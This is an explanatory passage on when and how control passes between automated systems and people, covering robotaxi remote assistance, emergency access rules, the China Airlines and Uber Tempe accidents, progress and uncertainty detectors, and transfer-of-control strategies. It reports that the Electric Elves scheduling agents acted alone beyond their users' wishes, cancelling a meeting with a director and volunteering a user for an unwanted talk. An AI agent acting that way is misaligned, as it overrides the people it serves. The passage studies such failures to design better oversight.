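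If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained member of the same team can also prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour, over a short distance and at fixed steering angles. Waymo says that its staff have never used this tool outside training, and that nobody can start driving one of its cars remotely. But a person who uses the tool has some control over the car.

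Tesla's staff may do more. According to the company's letter of March 26, 2026, they can change a car's path, move it a short way forwards or backwards, lock or unlock its doors, reboot its systems and change its destination. Software assigns them to cars or riders that have asked for help, so they can't connect whenever they like. When everything else has failed, they may drive the car themselves at up to 10 miles an hour. They can take control only if the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less and its software grants access. Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla states a stricter condition, that direct control begins only from a standstill. The system also checks the connection and the car's health before it accepts any command.

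Tesla's arrangement has two weak points as an authority table. Tesla calls direct control temporary but doesn't specify a time or event that ends it. This last resort also requires the driving system to grant access, which it may be unable to do if a fault in that system stranded the car. Someone would then have to go to the car in person.

All seven companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* disputes this, citing a National Transportation Safety Board finding that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Letting a car refuse advice protects people only if the car can tell that the advice is wrong. One case doesn't show how often this happens, and the companies all declined to disclose how often their staff intervene.

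### When police and firefighters need the car moved

Someone other than the remote staff may most need to move a stopped car. The California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) recounts that in January 2023 San Francisco's transportation authority complained that driverless cars were blocking traffic for anywhere from minutes to hours. That August, Cruise cars blocked emergency responders, and one collided with a fire truck. In December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the road when a power cut knocked out the city's traffic signals.

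Sometimes a responder has to drive the car away, as the police officer did with the Waymo car that was blocking an ambulance after the shooting. According to the California Assembly, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) previously knew of immobilised cars only from social media and news reports. Companies must now report each time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. They must state how many minutes the car stood there, what staff tried first and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle.

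Section 38751 of California's Vehicle Code, which FindLaw reproduces, sets out who may do what in an emergency. Digital Policy Alert gives July 1, 2026 as the date of the emergency provisions in the matching DMV regulations. Companies must keep a telephone line for emergency officials and put a two-way voice link in each car, and a remote operator must answer either one within 30 seconds. The operator must be able to "immobilize" the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

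Read literally, the "or" in that list might allow a company to give its operators only the first power, which would not help an ambulance stuck behind a car that has already stopped. The rest of the section narrows this gap for cars with an override system, which lets someone at the scene move the car. Companies must give police and firefighters access to that system in an emergency and train them to use it. Inside Global Tech adds that each company's plan for dealing with responders must explain how to remove the vehicle from the road.

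As first responders, ambulance crews count as emergency officials and can ask the remote operator to act, but the clause on override access names only law enforcement and firefighters. For vehicles without driving controls, California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that manual intervention includes support from a remote driver. But Zoox, whose robotaxi has no steering wheel, told Markey in its letter that its staff do not drive remotely. An officer who finds a Zoox vehicle blocking a road may therefore have to rely on a remote employee to suggest a path and on the vehicle to accept it.

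EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas also tightened its rules in 2026, after robotaxis got in the way of first responders. The new rules require licences, emergency response plans and stronger oversight. A plan settles who may take control only if it lists the roles and their powers, because if it gives only a telephone number, whoever answers has to decide.

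### Quick access and proof of identity

Section 38751 does not specify how a company should check that a caller is a firefighter. A strict check could delay help for an injured person, but relaxing it too much would let a thief drive off in the car.

Markey's letter to the companies warned of impostors acting on a larger scale. MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026) quotes his warning that hostile actors could seize an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". The companies' replies make that seem less likely in the form he describes, because Waymo is the only one of the seven with staff abroad and says those staff can only advise. Someone who seized the centre could still send bad advice to many cars at once, and the school bus case shows that a car may follow it.

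People can also interfere without claiming any role. In 2023 activists stopped driverless cars in San Francisco by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Making a machine easy for anyone to stop also makes it easy to stop for no good reason, and designers have to accept some needless stops.

Whether an identity check is worthwhile depends on what the person could do after passing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 genuine rescuers and 5 impostors ask to move a robot. A check stops 4 of the impostors but wrongly turns away 20 rescuers. If a successful impostor does harm *H* and turning away a rescuer does harm *C*, the check is worthwhile only when *H* is more than five times *C*. If the check also delays the other 980 rescuers, *H* must be larger still. An impostor who can use the robot's arm to open a chemical valve might do that much harm, but one who can only move the robot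 slowly, at 0.3 metres a second, rarely will.

The team can therefore ask for proof in proportion to the power involved. It can also do the checking before an emergency, as California does in its rules for closing an area to driverless cars. An official who wants to issue closure orders notifies the company in advance, and the company has 30 business days to supply everything the official needs to send them. During an emergency, the official sends a message naming the area, and the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. The message must state how long the order lasts, though the official may extend it.

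If someone has not registered, a remote employee may be able to confirm their role by looking through the vehicle's cameras and asking a question or two. This requires a working connection to the vehicle. A uniform seen on camera is also weak evidence, since anyone can buy a reflective jacket.

In the plant, the site commander could give each firefighter an electronic tag at the gate, and the robot would read the tag when she touches the panel. A crew that arrives from the next town without tags could still move the robot, but only ten metres at a time, with its camera recording and its arm locked.

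## Recognising in time that control should change hands

An authority table sets out who may take control of the plant robot, but somebody or something must first notice that control should change hands. This is hardest to notice while the automation is still correcting a growing problem, because the corrections also hide it, as the autopilot's do in Woods and Sarter's icing example. Before an accident in 1985, a lot of warning went unused.

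### An engine failure over the Pacific

On February 19, 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 with 274 people on board was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles on autopilot at about 41,000 feet. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later reconstructed the flight from its data recorder. According to the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the outer engine on the right wing failed to speed up with the others after some turbulence, then lost power completely. The other three engines then pushed the aircraft into a turn and roll to the right.

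The autopilot resisted by turning the control wheel to the left. It could not move the rudder, which pilots use to counter uneven thrust, and could turn the wheel only about 23 degrees.

| Time | Wheel turned left by | Aircraft's bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° | About 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | About 20° | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° (the autopilot's limit) | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | About 22.9° | Level |
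| 10:14:33 | 22° | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° | 64° right |

When the autopilot reached its limit, the aircraft was still almost level, but it was losing speed and needed more correction as it slowed. The captain was concentrating on the engine and the falling airspeed. He disengaged the autopilot to push the nose down faster, and the aircraft rolled over and fell more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. He regained control at about 9,500 feet. Two people were seriously injured, and the forces of the descent tore away parts of the tail.

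The NTSB named the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his instruments as the probable cause, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. Evidence in the record supports this judgement. Boeing's training manual told pilots to adjust the rudder until the wheel was roughly centred before they disengaged the autopilot, but the captain used no rudder. The first officer also warned him about the falling speed and the bank.

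Woods and Sarter think that a label such as "human error" explains little, because it leaves out what made the error likely. They distinguish between data that is available and data that people can easily interpret. In their research, crews usually discovered from the aircraft's unexpected behaviour, rather than from the displays, that they had misunderstood the automation. The wheel in front of the captain showed how hard the autopilot was working, but a slowly turning wheel is easy to miss when an engine has just failed.

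### Signalling effort in stages

In a well-coordinated crew, a pilot who needs more and more force to keep the wings level tells the other pilot. Woods and Sarter want automation to similarly indicate when it is having trouble, taking extreme action, nearing the limit of its authority, or competing with someone else for the same control surface.

A single alarm at a fixed threshold is a poor way to signal that control should change hands, because designers often set the threshold too early or too late. Woods and Sarter propose feedback that becomes stronger in stages. On the China Airlines flight, a first signal at half the autopilot's limit would have come by 10:13:10, at least 33 seconds before the autopilot reached the limit and 83 seconds before the bank reached 23 degrees to the right. The captain would have had time to use the rudder, though nobody can know whether he would have acted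 on the signal.

How fast the effort grows also matters. Suppose that in the plant, one of the robot's tracks is slipping on oil and the steering software compensates. To use invented numbers, if the software is using 60 per cent of its available correction and this rises by 2 percentage points a second, it will reach its limit in 20 seconds. An alarm fixed at 90 per cent would leave the operator 5 seconds, or only 2 if the correction rises by 5 points a second. The team could instead have the software send a takeover request when it calculates that it will reach its limit within 15 seconds, which would be at 70 per cent in the slow case and 25 per cent in the fast one. Before then, a bar on the screen could show the effort without interrupting anyone.

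Such forecasts can be badly wrong. The China Airlines autopilot went from 7 to 20 degrees in about 30 seconds. At that rate it would have reached its limit 7 seconds later, but it took 33 seconds. A warning based on this forecast would have come early, but one for a problem that is speeding up would come late.

Woods and Sarter also warn against too much feedback. A tone that sounds whenever the autopilot adjusts something carries little information, and crews silence alarms that distract them from more serious work. Adding a separate alarm for each new problem makes this worse. They treat staged feedback as a design goal, and designers still have to find the right levels by testing prototypes with crews.

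### Comparing progress with a plan

Effort is a useful signal only while the robot can still do its task. A robot stuck behind a box may make no effort at all, so its software needs a different measure. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, built a switcher that compares the robot's progress with an ideal driver's. The switcher is mixed-initiative, meaning either the operator or the software can start a transfer.

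A route planner acts as the ideal driver, or "expert". It has a map of the building, the robot's position and its destination, but no information about unexpected obstacles or sensor noise. It continually calculates how fast the robot should be moving along the best route. The error at time *t* is the difference between that speed and the robot's actual speed:

*e*ₜ = *s*_expert − *s*_robot

A robot slows briefly for many harmless reasons, so the software smooths the error:

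*E*ₜ = 0.06 × *e*ₜ + 0.94 × *E*ₜ₋₁

Each new reading contributes 6 per cent, and earlier readings contribute the rest. In the first version, control switched to the other party whenever *E* exceeded 0.07 metres a second. The researchers set the threshold and the 6 per cent weighting by replaying runs from an earlier experiment and looking for the values that best reproduced the moments when operators had chosen to switch.

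Suppose the robot has been keeping up with the plan and then stops. The largest possible error is 0.1 metres a second, because the planner takes into account how quickly the robot can accelerate. After *n* readings at that level, *E* is 0.1 × (1 − 0.94ⁿ). After 5 readings *E* is 0.027, so a short pause does not trigger a switch. *E* passes the threshold at the 20th reading. If the robot is slow rather than stopped, with a constant error of 0.08, *E* takes 34 readings to pass the threshold. With a constant error of 0.06, the software never switches.

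This version switched far too often in a small pilot study. Chiou and colleagues replaced it with fuzzy logic, which lets an error count as partly "medium" and partly "large". The new version switches only if the error is large and the robot is not reversing, because someone who is backing up is probably already getting the robot out of trouble.

### Two tests of the switcher

The first test used a simulated robot in an 11 by 13.5 metre arena. Sixteen people drove it from one end to the other and back. In one area, artificial noise disrupted the robot's laser sensor, which made its self-driving worse. In another, the operators had to compare pictures of rotated objects, which distracted them from driving.

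In the second test, 12 volunteers used a real robot to search three areas of a university building, two of them offices, for hazard signs and "victims". A toy meerkat represented a living victim and a teddy bear a dead one. A box that wasn't on the map narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces interfered with the laser, and one office had weak Wi-Fi.

| Who could switch between joystick and self-driving | Simulation: time | Simulation: workload score | Real robot: time | Real robot: workload score |
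|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (joystick only) | Not in this test | Not in this test | 366 s | 38.9 |
| Operator only | 419 s | 43.6 | 328 s | 25.9 |
| Software only | 392 s | 28.9 | Not in this test | Not in this test |
| Operator and software | 374 s | 33.2 | 350 s | 29.9 |

In the simulation, people finished fastest when both they and the software could switch control, and they found this less demanding than doing all the switching themselves. The operator-only results came from the same people seven months earlier, so some of the gain may be practice. When both could switch, the software made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average run, and for four people it made none. Part of the benefit may have come from reassurance. One participant said that "even if I completely neglect the robot, at least it will do something meaningful".

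Results with the real robot were less favourable. Operators who could switch control themselves were clearly faster than those with only a joystick. When the software could also switch control, the average time was between the other two, but with only 12 participants the differences were too small to be conclusive. Runs in which the software switched more often tended to take longer. Chiou and colleagues note that this could mean the software interfered with the operators, or that it switched more often for people who were struggling.

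They think the result was weaker mainly because operators sometimes left the planned route on purpose, for example to read a hazard sign, and the software registered this as poor progress. The operator and the software then competed for control. The measure had worked as designed, but the operator was no longer trying to follow the planned route.

The plant would have the same problem. An operator who stops the robot to look at a crack in a pipe produces the same large error as one who has collapsed. The software could show a question such as "Still inspecting?" before switching, but only if there is time for an answer. A progress measure also doesn't show whether the other party would do any better. Switching to the operator may help if the robot is stuck because the floor has given way, but if dust has blocked the camera, the operator can't see any more than the robot can.

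### When a learned robot is unsure

A route planner gives a clear standard for driving, but a robot that has learned from examples to sort debris or turn valves may have no such standard. Its software can instead estimate whether the robot's next action is likely to be wrong.

One method is conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a cut-off for when a model should ask. In 2023 researchers at Princeton University and Google DeepMind applied it in KnowNo, a system for robots that plan with a language model. The basic procedure works like this, with invented numbers:

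1. The team collects 99 practice situations, and a person marks the right action in each. The team records the probability that the model gave to that action.
2. The team sets the cut-off so that the right action reached it in 90 of the 99 situations. Suppose this cut-off is 0.2.
3. In a new situation, the software keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.2. If exactly one is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

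If the model gives "go left" 0.55, "go right" 0.35 and "stop" 0.10, two actions reach the threshold of 0.2, so the robot asks a person which to take. If "go left" gets 0.85, only that action reaches the threshold, and the robot goes left.

The method guarantees that the right action will be among those kept at least 90 per cent of the time, on average, as long as the new situations resemble the practice ones. That condition is hard to meet in an emergency. If the team practised in clean corridors, the guarantee doesn't cover a corridor full of smoke, where the robot most needs to recognise its limits. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many questions the robot asks. A poor model may keep several actions almost every time, leaving the operator to make most of the robot's decisions.

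Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. These models don't normally produce a short list of actions to choose from, so a failure detector can instead compare several movements generated for the same moment. Large differences between them suggest uncertainty. The detector can also look for patterns in the model's internal activity that preceded failures in earlier runs. Chiou and colleagues mention a related approach by Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, in which the software learns which controller to choose so that people intervene as little as possible.

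A detector's usefulness depends on its lead time as well as how many failures it catches. Suppose one detector catches 95 per cent of failures a second in advance, and another catches 80 per cent eight seconds in advance. At 0.5 metres a second, one second gives the plant robot half a metre to brake, but a person could do very little in that time. The first detector would be better for triggering an automatic stop and the second for sending a takeover request. A test that counts every alarm before the failure as a success would rank the first detector higher for both jobs.

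### How many calls are worth answering

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot takes 1,000 steps and 10 of them would fail. The detector catches 90 per cent of those 10 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990. The operator then gets about 59 calls, of which 9 are needed and about 50 are false alarms. If each call takes half a minute, the operator spends nearly half an hour on them.

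An operator who finds that five calls out of six are pointless will probably start to ignore them. The team could make the detector less sensitive. Suppose it then catches 7 of the 10 failures and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the good steps. The operator now gets about 17 calls, of which 7 are needed. The change avoids about 40 false alarms but misses two more failures, so it is worthwhile only if a missed failure does less harm than about 20 false alarms. That is probably true of a robot sorting empty boxes, but it is not true of one driving beside a hole.

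The same alarm is also more likely to be right in some places than in others. If the robot enters a badly damaged part of the plant where 100 steps in 1,000 would fail, the original detector makes about 135 calls, of which 90 are needed, so the operator now has good reason to answer every call. The software could therefore tell the operator how often recent alarms in similar conditions were right.

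### Holding back to avoid false alarms

Designers can also deal with false alarms by making the machine wait before it reacts, as Uber did in its self-driving test cars. On the evening of March 18, 2018, one of these cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one operator on board to take over in an emergency.

The NTSB found that the sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It repeatedly changed her classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and discarded her previous movements each time. It therefore kept predicting that she would stay where she was or move along the next lane.

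| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detects her, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | The classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 1.5 s | The software places her partly in the car's path and plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 s | She is fully in its path, and a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 s | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the software begins a gradual slowdown |
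| 0.02 s | The operator turns the steering wheel |

Uber called the delay "action suppression". During that second, the software held back the brakes while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator was supposed to deal with real emergencies, but the car gave her no alert when the delay began. Even after the delay ended, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision, not if it could only make the collision less severe.

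Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved the woman. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared for each second. A rough calculation from NTSB's figures suggests that if the car had started braking within that limit 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit her at about 35 miles an hour instead of 39. More could have been done in the preceding four seconds. The changing classifications were a sign that the software could not reliably identify something near the road. A quiet first-stage signal might have made the operator look up. However, NTSB does not report how often classifications changed on uneventful drives, and operators would soon have stopped noticing a signal that came every few seconds.

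Uber had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking system to switch off whenever the car drove itself, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's path. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. Without any action from the driver, the car would have missed her in 17 versions and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. These results come from the manufacturer and assume perfect sensors, but they suggest that using a second system with its own threshold is a safer way to deal with false alarms than giving the driver no warning.

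### Watching the person

Uber's design relied on an attentive operator. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least reduce the force of the impact. But this operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads that evening, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it.

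The NTSB attributed this to automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying close attention to a machine that usually works. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and the company had reduced the crew from two people to one. The 1986 report on the China Airlines accident had already noted that people are poor monitors, citing research and accident records. The remark about neglecting the robot in the simulation suggests that this complacency develops easily when software seems ready to help.

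The car had a camera facing the operator, but Uber could review the recordings only after a drive, and rarely did. If software had checked her gaze during the drive and sounded an alarm whenever she looked down for 3 seconds, the alarm would have gone off about seven times in the last three minutes before the crash. The final alarm would have come about 3 seconds before the impact, when the car was nearly 60 metres away. She was distracted so often that few of the alarms would have been false. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its test cars and began monitoring attention in real time.

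Gaze is only a rough guide, because someone can look at the road while thinking about something else. Uber also asked its operators to record events on a tablet, so they sometimes had a good reason to look away. Other signs may help. Chiou and colleagues describe a proposal by Bruemmer and colleagues to monitor how often an operator gives commands and how many are dangerous, and one by Adams and colleagues to detect states such as boredom, stress or drowsiness.

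The plant robot can't see its operator, and long periods without a command are normal while it drives itself. The operator's computer could therefore send the robot an automatic signal every second and, after 20 seconds without any input, ask the operator to press a button. If the signal stops, the link or the computer has failed. If the signal continues but nobody presses the button, the problem is probably the operator, and the second operator should get a call. Operators can get used to pressing the button without paying attention, so the computer might occasionally ask a question that requires looking at the picture, such as which side of the corridor the open door is on.

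## Choosing whom to ask, how long to wait and what to do if nobody answers

When the plant robot's software detects that it needs a person to take over, the person it asks may be busy, out of range or asleep. The team can plan for this with a transfer strategy, a sequence that sets out whom to ask, how long to wait and what to do if nobody answers. A short example is "Ask the operator, wait 15 seconds, then stop." In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) developed a way to compare such strategies after two simpler rules had failed in their own office.

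### Two rules that failed

In the second half of 2000, ten people in a research group's office at the University of Southern California relied on a system called Electric Elves, which gave each of them a software agent named Friday. Friday tracked its user's location, ordered lunch and could volunteer its user to give a talk. Its hardest job was deciding, shortly before a meeting, whether to tell the others that its user would be late. Friday often couldn't determine the right answer, which its user generally knew.

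The first version learned from its users' answers when to decide by itself and when to ask. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely, while the other people sat in the meeting room. The researchers then gave users five minutes to respond, after which Friday decided alone. This was an improvement, but when the system ran around the clock it failed badly in several ways:

- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
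- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- A Friday delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- The Friday that cancelled the director's meeting also volunteered its user for a presentation that he didn't want to give.

The five-minute limit was the same wherever the user was. People at their desks took five minutes on average to respond, and people with a handheld device took an hour. If the chance of an answer is the same in every minute, as the researchers assumed, 63 per cent of the people at their desks would answer within the limit but only 8 per cent of those with a handheld. With handheld users, Friday would therefore usually wait five minutes to no purpose and then decide alone.

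The limit also didn't depend on what Friday would do if nobody answered in time. Cancelling a meeting with the director does far more harm than starting it five minutes late, but Friday waited equally long before doing either.

### What a strategy is worth

Scerri and colleagues compare strategies using four quantities.

- **Decision quality** is the expected value of a decision by a particular person or machine. It includes both the chance of a mistake and the harm a mistake would do.
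- **Response probability** is the chance that this person answers by a given time.
- **Waiting cost** is the harm that builds up while nobody has decided. It rises until a deadline, after which further delay makes no difference.
- A **time-buying action** reduces the pressure for a price. Friday could postpone a meeting by 15 minutes, and a robot could back out of a doorway.

The expected utility of a strategy, meaning its average value over everything that might happen, is

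EU = ∫₀^∞ *p*(*t*) × [*Q*(*t*) − *W*(*t*)] d*t*

Here *p*(*t*) is the probability density of a decision at time *t*, *Q*(*t*) is the quality of a decision by whoever has control at that moment, and *W*(*t*) is the waiting cost up to then. If the robot asks a person and takes control back at time *T*, the formula splits into two parts:

EU = ∫₀ᵀ *p*(*t*) × [*Q*_person − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + *S*(*T*) × [*Q*_robot − *W*(*T*)]

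*S*(*T*) is the probability that the person still hasn't answered at time *T*. The first part covers the cases in which the person answers in time, and the second covers the rest.

A time-buying action moves the robot back along the waiting-cost curve. If the robot takes an action with cost *C* at time *a* to gain *D* seconds, a decision at a later time *t* has a total cost of *W*(*a*) + *W*(*t* − *D*) − *W*(*a* − *D*) + *C*. The action doesn't reduce the waiting cost *W*(*a*) already incurred, but from then on the cost grows as slowly as it did *D* seconds earlier.

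Scerri and colleagues derive three lemmas from this model. First, the robot should eventually take control back if, at some moment before the deadline, the expected cost of waiting longer exceeds the amount by which the person's decision would be better than the robot's. Second, buying time is worthwhile only if it reduces the expected cost of waiting by more than the action itself costs. Third, for any number of time-buying actions, some combination of costs, response times and decision qualities makes that number the best choice.

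Gaining extra time for a person to answer helps most when they are moderately likely to do so. If an answer is very unlikely, the robot gives something up for the extra time and probably still gets no answer. If the person is about to answer anyway, the robot needs little of the extra time.

### How long the plant robot should wait

Suppose the plant robot reaches a fork in a corridor and asks the operator which branch to take. The numbers in this example are invented. The operator's decision is worth 10 points on average, and the robot's own guess is worth 4. The operator's response time has an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 seconds, so the chance of an answer is about 5 per cent in every second, however long the robot has already waited. The robot creeps forward while it waits and uses up the space it needs for turning, so the penalty for waiting grows at an increasing rate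 and is 0.01*t*² points after *t* seconds.

| Strategy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Decide alone at once | 4 |
| Ask and wait indefinitely | 2 |
| Ask, then take control back after 15 seconds | 5.8 |
| Ask for 15 seconds, pause and back up to the fork, ask for 15 seconds more, then take control back | 6.4 |

Waiting indefinitely is the worst of the four options, although it always gets the better decision eventually. The average of *t*² for this distribution is 800, so waiting loses an average of 8 points and leaves 2 of the 10. Most answers come fairly quickly, but the few that take a minute or more each deduct at least 36 points.

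With a 15-second limit, the operator has a 53 per cent chance of answering in time. Those cases contribute 5.28 points, minus 0.32 for waiting. In the other 47 per cent, the robot makes a decision worth 4 points, less 2.25 for the wait, which contributes another 0.83. The total is about 5.8 points.

The best limit for these numbers is 15 seconds. Each further second of waiting brings a 5 per cent chance of gaining 6 points, an expected gain of 0.3 points. After *t* seconds, the penalty for waiting grows by 0.02*t* points a second, which reaches 0.3 at 15 seconds. The same comparison works for any person with a steady chance of answering, so a team can set a limit without solving the integral.

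If the operator has not answered after 15 seconds, the robot can make a decision worth 4 points or back up to the fork, a position worth 5.8. Backing up subtracts 0.5 points and resets the clock for the waiting penalty, so it is better by about 1.3 points. The robot needs to back up in 47 per cent of cases, so this option adds 0.6 points to the value of the whole strategy.

If the penalty for backing up is always 0.5, the robot will face the same choice 15 seconds later and back up again for the same reason. It would shuttle back and forth for as long as nobody answered, much like the Friday that delayed a meeting almost 50 times. In practice, the penalty usually grows with each delay. If it doubles each time, the second pause carries a penalty of 1 and is still worthwhile, but the third carries a penalty of 2 and isn't. Scerri and colleagues built in a similar limit, and their later version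 could never postpone a meeting more than three times.

### When the robot should never take control back

Now suppose that the corridor is empty and the robot stands still while it waits. It loses only time, at a constant 0.2 points a second. Each additional second of waiting is still worth 0.3 points, which is always more than the robot loses, so it should never take control back. Waiting indefinitely yields 6 points on average, compared with about 5.1 for taking control back after 15 seconds. If the robot lost 0.4 points a second, it should not ask at all.

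This follows from the first lemma, but only if the operator's chance of answering stays the same however long the silence lasts. In an emergency it rarely does, because a long silence suggests that the request never arrived. Suppose there is initially a 20 per cent chance that the link has failed and nobody will answer. After 14 seconds of silence, that chance has risen to a third. The expected benefit of waiting another second is then only 0.2, no more than the loss it causes, so the robot should take control back after all.

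The operator's computer could remove much of this doubt by automatically confirming that the request has reached the screen. The robot could then wait longer if it receives the confirmation, or quickly try someone else if it doesn't.

### Whom to ask first

It can be better to first ask someone who answers quickly than the person with the best judgement. Suppose the firefighter is standing next to the robot at the fork. Her decision is worth 8 points because she doesn't know the inspection plan, but she answers in 5 seconds on average. With the original waiting penalty of 0.01*t*², asking her yields 7.5 points, compared with 5.8 for asking the operator. She can be on the list only if the team's authority table lets her answer this kind of question.

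The robot could also ask the operator and the firefighter at once and accept the first answer. This would yield about 8.1, since one of them would answer within 4 seconds on average. Scerri and colleagues left simultaneous requests out of their model. The calculation doesn't account for the interruption to the second person, who may be carrying a casualty, or for what happens if the operator answers "left" two seconds after the robot has gone right on the firefighter's advice. The software would have to withdraw the request from one screen as soon as someone answered on the other.

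Interruptions are a drawback even when the robot asks only one person. The office system assigned each request a penalty based on how it reached the user, with a larger penalty for a message to a mobile phone than for a box on a computer screen.

To find out how long a strategy needs to be, the researchers generated random groups of 3 to 25 people or agents and calculated the best strategy for each. In 70 per cent of cases, it included more than one transfer of control. When waiting did little harm, it was usually best to hand the decision to the best decider and leave it there. When waiting did a lot of harm, it was usually best to give that decider a brief chance and then take control back. Longer sequences were mainly useful when the harm was moderate. Every group included an agent that could decide instantly but less well than the others, and the harm from waiting grew exponentially.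 Both assumptions favour taking control back, so the 70 per cent figure may not apply to robots that can wait safely.

### The office system's second attempt

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed rules with a Markov decision process, a method that lists the situations an agent may face and calculates the best action in each, taking later consequences into account. Friday distinguished 2,800 situations for each meeting, based on factors such as the user's location, the time left and the number of earlier delays. Estimates from the simpler model show why one rule could not cover them all.

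| Meeting and user's location | Friday decides alone | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | About −60 million | 31.4 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | Lower still | 14.6 |

The very large negative values come from the assumption that the harm from waiting grows exponentially, so they shouldn't be taken literally. The other columns are more informative and show that asking was very valuable when the user sat at a desk before a small meeting, but had no benefit when the user was away and a large meeting was about to start.

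The calculation also showed that as the researchers raised the penalty for delays, Friday asked its user more often at first and then less often. They had not seen this pattern reported before. When the penalty is small, a mistake does little harm, so Friday can decide alone. When it is very large, Friday can safely rule out a delay. Friday needs the user most when the penalty is in between, because the right choice is then unclear.

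Users could add their own rules. Some forbade Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime, and a user could forbid it from acting alone in the last five minutes before a meeting. These rules let people keep a decision for themselves without estimating probabilities.

Over seven months, the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings changed time or didn't take place, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes alone. None of the four earlier failures recurred, and the remaining mistakes were mostly requests that came a few minutes too early. These results are encouraging, but the users were ten colleagues, including the researchers, and nobody kept using the old rules for comparison. Some users also adapted to the agents by arriving a minute or two early, in case Friday decided they were late and delayed the meeting.

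The researchers found that three lines of code did almost as well as the full calculation for one of Friday's jobs, choosing a speaker for the weekly meeting. The software collected bids, gave the group's leader a chance to decide and then chose someone itself. The simple version worked because conditions hardly varied from week to week. A robot team could similarly start with a fixed sequence for each row of its authority table, and calculate more only where response times or stakes vary a lot.

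### A power cut in San Francisco

In the office, each agent had its own user. A company with thousands of driverless cars has far fewer people to answer their requests, so each car's chance of a quick response depends on how many others need help at the same time.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Waymo's letter to Markey gives the median one-way signal time as about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. The whole exchange, including the time an assistant needs to look at the scene and reply, takes "a matter of seconds" on average. The car usually resolves its question before anyone answers.

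Markey had also asked for the worst case, which the letter does not give. His office obtained worst-case transmission times of 500 milliseconds from May Mobility and 333 milliseconds from Zoox. Transmission time matters little if nobody is free to read the message, and an average of a few seconds does not show how long vehicles would wait if many asked for help at once.

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage*. Traffic signals went dark over a large area.

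Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post about the power cut, explains that a car sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may go. The company had introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. This time its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Cars waited in the road for replies, which made the traffic jams worse. Waymo suspended its service shortly before 6 p.m. and directed its cars to pull over.

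*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the effects. Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times, and after 96 per cent of those stops the car eventually drove on without anyone having to fetch it. Some later accounts misreported the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars, nearly twice as many as Waymo had there.

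City dispatchers also struggled to reach Waymo. They made 31 calls to its line for first responders and spent more than two and a half hours on them, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A disabled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a street while firefighters were headed to a fire. A car also held up a bus or tram for 41 minutes.

Six months earlier, on June 8, 2025, the city had a similar but smaller problem. Dispatchers called the same line five times, for a total of 38 minutes, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

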